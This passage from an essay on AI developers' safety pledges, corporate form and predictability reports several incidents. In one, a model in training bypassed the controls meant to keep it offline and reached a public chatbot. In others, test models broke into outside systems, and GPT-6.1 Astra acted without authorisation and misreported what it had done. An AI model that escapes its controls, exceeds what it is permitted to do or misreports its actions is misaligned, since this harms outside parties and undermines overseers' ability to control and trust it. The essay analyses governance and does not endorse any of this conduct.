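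Directors with a mission may decide differently. They might keep a costly pledge because they believe in the safeguards, or drop one because they think a pause would leave the public worse off. Anthropic gave this second kind of reason when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

### Anthropic's pledge before and after February 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The October 2024 version kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", according to the changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

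Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic would no longer follow its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when their abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote about these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

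The remaining promises to delay depend on competitors. This table compares the old pledge with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, for a highly capable model without adequate safeguards.

| Position of competitors | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Pause | Delay until Anthropic can make a strong safety case or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
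| All who have or will soon have one can show strong safety measures | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one has or will soon have one, with weak safety measures | Pause | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" it |

"Highly capable" here means specifically that either the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, the threshold would require a year of progress equivalent to roughly an 81-fold increase.

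The policy's other thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work. None is defined by hacking skill, so the finished model in the earlier example might not trigger any promise to delay. Yet Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking skill. A forecaster who relied only on the policy could underestimate the company's caution.

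Some of the remaining promises are easier to use in a forecast. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. These protections include automated filters, access controls and rewards for people who find weaknesses. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic won't sell a model with dangerous biological knowledge to the public without such filters.

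### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics replied

Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also hoped that its policy would lead to industry standards or laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules.

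In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He called the new version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and because phrases such as "strong argument" leave much to its judgment. He also cited Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not follow its own recommendations for the industry, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

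Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company could have made its original pledge conditional on what competitors did. Instead it made an unconditional promise and withdrew it before it had forced a pause, much as the theory of time inconsistency would predict. Anthropic's directors may sincerely believe that a pause would harm the public, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the company acted out of greed. But an employee who had joined because of the pledge lost it whatever the directors' motives were.

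A conditional pledge may be easier to keep, because it does not require the company to fall behind a careless rival. But it is less useful for forecasting, because its conditions depend on Anthropic's view of its competitors, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to be sure. Suppose an outsider thinks a delay is 90% likely if Anthropic believes it has a significant lead and 30% likely otherwise. If she can't tell what Anthropic believes and gives each possibility an even chance, her forecast of a delay is 60%.

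The new policy also gives the trustees a role that the charter does not. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve its Risk Report, a regular public assessment of its models' dangers. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide by themselves. The board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so it could remove the trustees' veto, though the trustees could respond by replacing directors.

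Anthropic must publish any amendment to its Responsible Scaling Policy by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes were small, and some strengthened oversight.

Some revisions removed promises that outsiders might have used to predict a developer's behavior. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but had not published everything the original promise required. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision. Anthropic later said it had defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete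 noted that the detailed early-warning tests were still missing.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the revision, Fortune reported, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

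The revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

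OpenAI disclosed that its safety standards could depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic made a similar disclosure. The clause allowing this makes OpenAI's decisions harder to forecast than a fixed limit would, because outsiders also have to predict what the least careful developer will do. But a fixed limit is little use to them if the company would abandon it under pressure. OpenAI's promise to announce an adjustment to its standards helps only if the announcement comes well before the release.

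The clause is also subject to the mission-only rule in OpenAI's charter. Directors could lower a requirement because a rival's launch had made a delay less useful to the public, but not because the rival was taking customers. Outsiders would see the same adjustment either way.

In a May 2026 post on its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so forecasters should not assume that the Preparedness Framework's 2025 wording will last.

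### Checking developers against their own promises

Researchers can score companies on whether they do what they promised. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned eight promises that companies had made to the Biden administration into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

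A zero in that study means that the researchers found no public evidence of security precautions. A company that keeps its precautions secret, perhaps for good reasons, scores the same as one that has none. The scores therefore measure what an informed outsider can verify and are a less reliable guide to how companies behave in private.

Companies can also report their own failures to keep their commitments. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) listed several times it had not followed the policy to the letter. One set of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and responded partly by making the policy more flexible, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

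Under the current policy, Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. The goal was to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. This is useful evidence that Anthropic finishes what it plans, but little evidence of whether it would keep a promise that would delay a lucrative model.

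Outside reviewers with access to private data can test harder judgments. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with access to a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published review, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the removal affected the findings.

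METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then. On 2 November, Anthropic had told investors that it might be approaching its threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Its updated filing on 10 November treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), which cited Gizmodo.

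This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Anthropic had rewritten the definition in July and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under that definition, AI could do much of the research without meeting the threshold if overall progress stayed at its usual pace. Even people who know the rule and have seen private test results can therefore disagree about whether it applies, and outsiders have only the public report to go on.

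Anthropic has promised to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could catch a late report, but won't assess whether Anthropic was right to release a model.

### What outsiders can enforce

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories include public benefit corporations and conventional companies, and the same terms apply to both. The accord is voluntary, and there is no legal penalty for breaking it.

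A president can still punish a company that displeases him, as Trump did when he ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. But that threat could make a company drop a safety commitment as easily as keep one, so it does little to help a forecaster predict which the company will do.

Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to admitting them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави* reported that Amodei's proposal would let evaluators publish their main findings on risks and incidents without the company editing their conclusions. By November, Anthropic had begun working with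 embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

In the earlier example, evaluators could raise the chance of enforcement from 30% to 50% by making a broken pledge harder to hide, which would be enough for the company to keep the pledge. Evaluators have no power to stop a launch, so they would achieve less if customers and staff didn't react to what they published. Their access may also be narrower than the pledge suggests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wrote that neither company was giving evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

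California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, so it would take at least 2,000 violations to offset a $2 billion gain from breaking the framework. The law probably deters breaches mainly by making them public and embarrassing.

Developers can also write a separate, thinner document to comply with the law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to the California and European rules. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized the compliance framework as weaker and as lacking binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. A forecaster who wants to know which promises a court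 might enforce should start with these legal documents, even though the voluntary policies are more ambitious.

Illinois's audit law adds an outside check that does not depend on a developer's goodwill. An auditor can increase the chance that someone discovers a broken promise, but needs a clear standard to audit against. It can easily establish whether a company tested its filters before a release, but will have more trouble deciding whether the company made a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk was contained.

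The state laws apply to developers based on what they build and how large they are, so converting from a PBC to a conventional company would not remove a developer's duties under them. Unlike the balancing duty, a voluntary policy is also not tied to legal form, since any board can adopt one.

Amodei has proposed going further by letting regulators block the training, internal use or release of models they judge too dangerous, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that the plan also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop their successors. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supported mandatory risk reports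 but asked who would audit them and worried that any developer could game them.

A law that binds every developer would also weaken Anthropic's reason for dropping its original pledge, because a company that paused would no longer fall behind less careful rivals in the same country. If rivals had to wait too, the gain from an early release in the example might fall from $2 billion to $500 million. With a $5 billion penalty, the company would then have a financial reason to keep its pledge if the chance of enforcement were above 10%.

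## Whether developers with a single objective behave more predictably

There is little sign that outsiders predicted the decisions of Google, Meta and xAI in 2025 and 2026 correctly more often than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. They should have if a duty to weigh several interests makes a developer harder to forecast. But there are few such decisions, and the companies differ in so many other ways that a real difference in predictability could easily go unnoticed.

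### What a fair comparison would need

Forecasters would have to write down their predictions before each decision, because almost any choice looks obvious afterwards. A researcher could then grade the predictions with a Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives the finished model a 90% chance of delay, 8% of release and 2% of withholding. If the developer delays, her score is 0.1² + 0.08² + 0.02², or about 0.02. If it releases, her score is about 1.66. A less confident forecast of 40%, 35% and 25% would score about 0.55 after a delay and 0.65 after a release. A developer is more predictable if well-informed forecasters average a lower score on its decisions.

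The comparison would also have to use similar decisions, because predicting whether a company will delay a model that can break into computers is a different task from predicting whether it will revise its ethics policy. The companies should differ mainly in legal form, with similar products, finances, rivals and voting rights.

The comparison would also need many decisions. If forecasters were right 80% of the time about conventional developers and 60% about PBCs, a study would need about 80 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference by the usual statistical standard. It would need more if several decisions had a common cause. To learn how stable each developer's choices are, the forecasters would have to repeat the exercise after a new chief executive arrived or the company listed its shares.

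### Eight decisions from 2025 and 2026

The third column gives what an outsider could have inferred from the company's legal objective alone.

| Date | Developer and legal form | What the objective implied | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google, conventional | Either choice, since military work brings revenue but can cost staff and reputation | Dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance |
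| February 2026 | Anthropic, PBC | Either choice | Refused to lift its limits on military uses of Claude |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic, PBC | Either choice | Restricted access to Mythos Preview |
| By September 2026 | Meta, conventional | Either choice, since a delay costs sales but may prevent lawsuits | Delayed a Muse model for several months |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, PBC with a mission-only rule on safety | Caution, since directors could not count lost sales | Paused part of its training for two weeks |
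| August 2026 | Anthropic, PBC | Either choice | Paused its riskier training for several weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, PBC with a mission-only rule on safety | Caution, for the same reason | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, PBC with a mission-only rule on safety | Caution, for the same reason | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

In five of the eight cases, the objective was compatible with either choice. The five include all the cases involving the two conventional companies, so having one objective did not help an outsider predict what those companies would do. The objective gave some guidance only in OpenAI's three cases, and even there the mission could have justified carrying on if the directors thought a pause would help a more careless rival.

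Eight decisions by four companies are far fewer than the 160 the study would need. The selection is also biased, because a developer that tests a model and releases it on schedule seldom makes the news. Anyone who fills in the third column now also already knows what happened.

### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled model

OpenAI first paused training after agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused training of its frontier models and moved resources to safety. The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for models OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

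The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model in training bypassed the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

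Someone who had followed the summer's events could have forecast OpenAI's September pause with some confidence. Its length would have been harder to forecast, because OpenAI had promised only to wait until it had taken further precautions. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The difference between 11 days and three months matters a great deal to a rival planning its own launch. It also affects how much an observer can learn about the company from the pause, since almost any developer could tolerate an 11-day delay.

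OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The model sometimes took actions that users had not authorized, without asking them first, and it did not always accurately report what it had done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". In Mint's description of the trade-off, the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but the same persistence could lead it to act without permission.

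The cancellation is a weaker test of OpenAI's mission-only rule than it appears. A company that cared only about profit might also have held the model back, because business customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and gives a false account of its work. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

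Anthropic's August pause had a similar cause, as its models had broken into the systems of outside organizations during tests. On 31 August the company wrote that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic responded much as OpenAI did, even though it has no mission-only rule.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

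Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department put more money at risk than a short pause would. In February 2026, Dario Amodei refused to back down over his concern that the government could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

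In March, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using the company's products. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, a federal court in California rejected one as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

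The two judges in the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized and necessary. They did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A military customer that cannot predict what the next version of Claude will refuse may have to plan as if it will refuse necessary work.

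Outsiders could have predicted Amodei's own conduct in the dispute more easily, by taking him at his word. He had stated his limits publicly, and he kept to them after the government threatened the company and then carried out the threat.

The refusal is still weak evidence about legal form, because a conventional board could also have refused surveillance work to avoid losing engineers and foreign customers. It is also unclear whether shareholders lost anything. Eight weeks after the ruling, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its share offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

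The final cost is uncertain because Anthropic has asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

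### Google's change of mind

Google has changed its policy on military work. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security, among other aims.

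Google was a conventional company both when it pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and when it dropped the pledge in 2025. In 2018 its directors could reasonably think that a staff revolt would cost more than its Pentagon contract was worth. By 2025 governments wanted to buy far more AI, and rivals were selling it to them. Long-run profit could justify both decisions, so an outsider who knew Google's objective could have guessed that the pledge might not last but would have struggled to predict when it would end.

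The company with several objectives kept its limits on military use under heavy pressure, while the company with one objective withdrew its pledge. This comparison supports only a weak conclusion, because in February, the same month that Amodei refused the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause development when its safeguards fell short. An outsider who trusted every limit Anthropic had published would have correctly predicted only one of these two decisions.

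### Why Meta is an imperfect comparison

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on 15 September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) said the delay was for further tests and security reviews. In the post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), Zuckerberg argued that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions and that developers face significant liability if their models do harm. He called the delay "clearly the right thing for people and for us".

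If he is right, a conventional company can become about as cautious as a PBC by pursuing profit. Safety failures can be expensive. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reported. If delaying a model for three months costs $2 billion in sales and removes the risk of an $18 billion settlement, the delay pays for itself when that risk is above about 11%.

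But the settlement also shows why Meta is a poor example of single-objective governance. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise the issue at Meta's annual meetings, and the company had resisted. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so Meta follows his view of what is good for shareholders even when some of them disagree. A forecaster therefore has to study his judgment, much as she has to study that of Anthropic's seven founders.

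Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, and Alphabet's two founders have long held a majority of its votes. Comparing these companies with Anthropic therefore largely means comparing different sets of founders. Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop AI models and give each share one vote, are better examples of companies whose directors answer to ordinary shareholders.

Founder control can also make a conventional company harder to predict. Tesla has no public benefit in its charter, yet its shares are notoriously volatile and react to Musk's latest social media posts, as The Straits Times noted. The number of Tesla's objectives does not explain that volatility.

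### What xAI's change of form reveals

xAI comes closest to a natural experiment, because one company changed its legal form while its founder and business stayed the same. It began in March 2023 as a conventional company and then had benefit status for only about 13 months, until May 2024. Its declared purpose during that time was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment, according to the Future of Life Institute.

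xAI's benefit status ended some 15 months before this became public in August 2025. In January 2025, Cyprus Mail still named xAI beside Anthropic as a developer that had adopted the status. So, for more than a year, people who wrote about the company could not tell from its behavior whether it still had the status. If the status had strongly affected xAI's decisions, its conduct should have changed when the status ended, and close observers might have noticed.

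The test is limited because few people were looking for a change in xAI's conduct, and the company was young, with little earlier conduct to compare. Its stated purpose was so general that almost any product would satisfy it. A PBC with a narrower mission and directors whom the founder could not replace might have behaved differently after losing its status.

xAI also shows that the form can be easy to abandon. When SpaceX, a conventional corporation, bought the company in 2026, xAI had no benefit status left to lose. Investors who bought SpaceX shares in June acquired an AI developer that had been a benefit corporation about two years earlier.

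Three large American developers have been benefit corporations, and one has given up that status. Three cases are too few to estimate how likely the other two are to do the same, especially because they face different obstacles. OpenAI's foundation can veto a change to the mission clause, while Anthropic's founders control most of the general vote. An outsider forecasting whether a developer will remain a benefit corporation should start by asking who can end that status and what they would gain.

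### Listed public benefit corporations outside AI

Other industries have more companies to study but fewer examples of difficult choices. Cyprus Mail reported that Jens Dammann, a researcher at the University of Texas, counted 19 listed public benefit corporations (PBCs) as of December 2023. Boston 25 News reported that the listed PBCs were all much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI.

Under its "Buy a Pair, Give a Pair" program, Warby Parker donates one pair of glasses for each pair it sells. If the company sells 100,000 more pairs next year, an outsider can predict roughly 100,000 more donated pairs without knowing anything about its directors. A developer of AI models has no equally simple rate for trading sales against safety.

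CNA reported that Lemonade, an insurer, describes charitable giving as a core feature of its products. Its directors may disagree about how much to give, but a larger gift mainly costs shareholders money. The directors of an AI developer may have to decide whether to expose people who never bought its product to a serious attack. Years of steady conduct at Lemonade or Warby Parker would therefore be weak evidence of how a PBC handles such a decision.

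The software company Veeva Systems went public as a conventional company in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2021. Financial analysts forecast listed companies' revenue, so a researcher could compare the analysts' errors at Veeva before and after the conversion. But the errors would mostly reflect demand for its software, and the pandemic would distort the years around 2021. Analysts could also predict revenue accurately without being able to predict whether the board would accept a takeover bid.

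Etsy, an online marketplace, decided in 2017 not to convert to a public benefit corporation, partly because of legal uncertainty. Converting would have given its directors duties that no court had yet explained and that the company could not easily shed. Delaware's 2020 amendment and the MPower decision have since reduced both obstacles. Etsy's choice is evidence that a company may find the courts hard to predict, which is separate from whether outsiders find the company hard to predict.

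Investors' reactions when companies convert to PBCs could show whether shareholders expect the new duties to cost them money. But there are so few listed PBCs that a study could miss a small reaction. Suppose each company's share price typically moves by 5% for unrelated reasons in the three days around an announcement. The average across 19 companies would have a standard error of 5%/√19, or about 1.1%, so the average reaction would have to be at least about 3% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Some of the 19 were already PBCs when they listed, so there were fewer conversions. With five conversions, the average reaction would have to be at least about 6%.

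Share-price volatility is an even weaker guide to predictability. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, a fall of about 13%, while the company's charter and directors stayed the same. A volatile share price may reflect interest rates, rivals' products or investors' enthusiasm, so an investor could correctly forecast every decision of Anthropic's board and still lose money.

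Ann Lipton, a professor of corporate law at Tulane, told Reuters that in practice, shareholders dictate how closely a public benefit corporation (PBC) keeps to its mission. If so, most publicly traded PBCs should be about as predictable as conventional companies, but her point applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Other reasons the companies behaved alike

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all chose delay at some point in 2026, although their legal duties differ. Security incidents may explain much of this. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents in which test versions of their models reached other organizations' systems. After such an incident, a board has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and another attack, whatever its charter requires.

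Suppose a PBC would pause training after an incident like that 90% of the time and a conventional company 75% of the time. An outsider who initially thought a company equally likely to be either, then saw it pause, could raise the probability that it was a PBC only to about 55%. Several pauses in one summer would add little evidence if the same fear caused them all.

Government pressure also applied to every large developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed the same White House accord in September, and state safety laws do not depend on a company's legal form. Customers may have pushed the companies in the same direction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in September that companies should not release products they are not confident are safe, and that market pressure would hold them to account, according to ETV Bharat. His argument is reasonable for faults that hurt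 the buyer, such as an agent that misreports its work, but much less convincing for a model that serves its buyers well and helps a few of them attack strangers.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is therefore more informative than OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Many customers would have paid for Mythos's hacking capabilities, and outsiders would have borne much of the harm. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to restrict it, since an attack using Mythos could have led to lawsuits and new regulation shortly before its share sale.

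Competition can also lead companies with the same legal form to act differently. OpenAI had a new flagship model on sale by mid-November, while Anthropic postponed its next model to January, as Mathur reported. Both are PBCs, so an outsider forecasting from legal form alone would have expected them to move at a similar pace.

Anthropic's listing is a better test than most because the company keeps its legal form while gaining many new investors. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company may cloud safety decisions that could hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. Staff also have more at stake, as NPR estimated that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity, or about $44 million each on average. Amodei promised on the day of the listing not to bend to business pressure. Forecasters could record now how likely they think Anthropic is to delay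 its next few models, and under what conditions, then compare their forecasts with what it does. They could also do this for OpenAI both before and after its shares begin trading, since it has postponed its listing until 2027.
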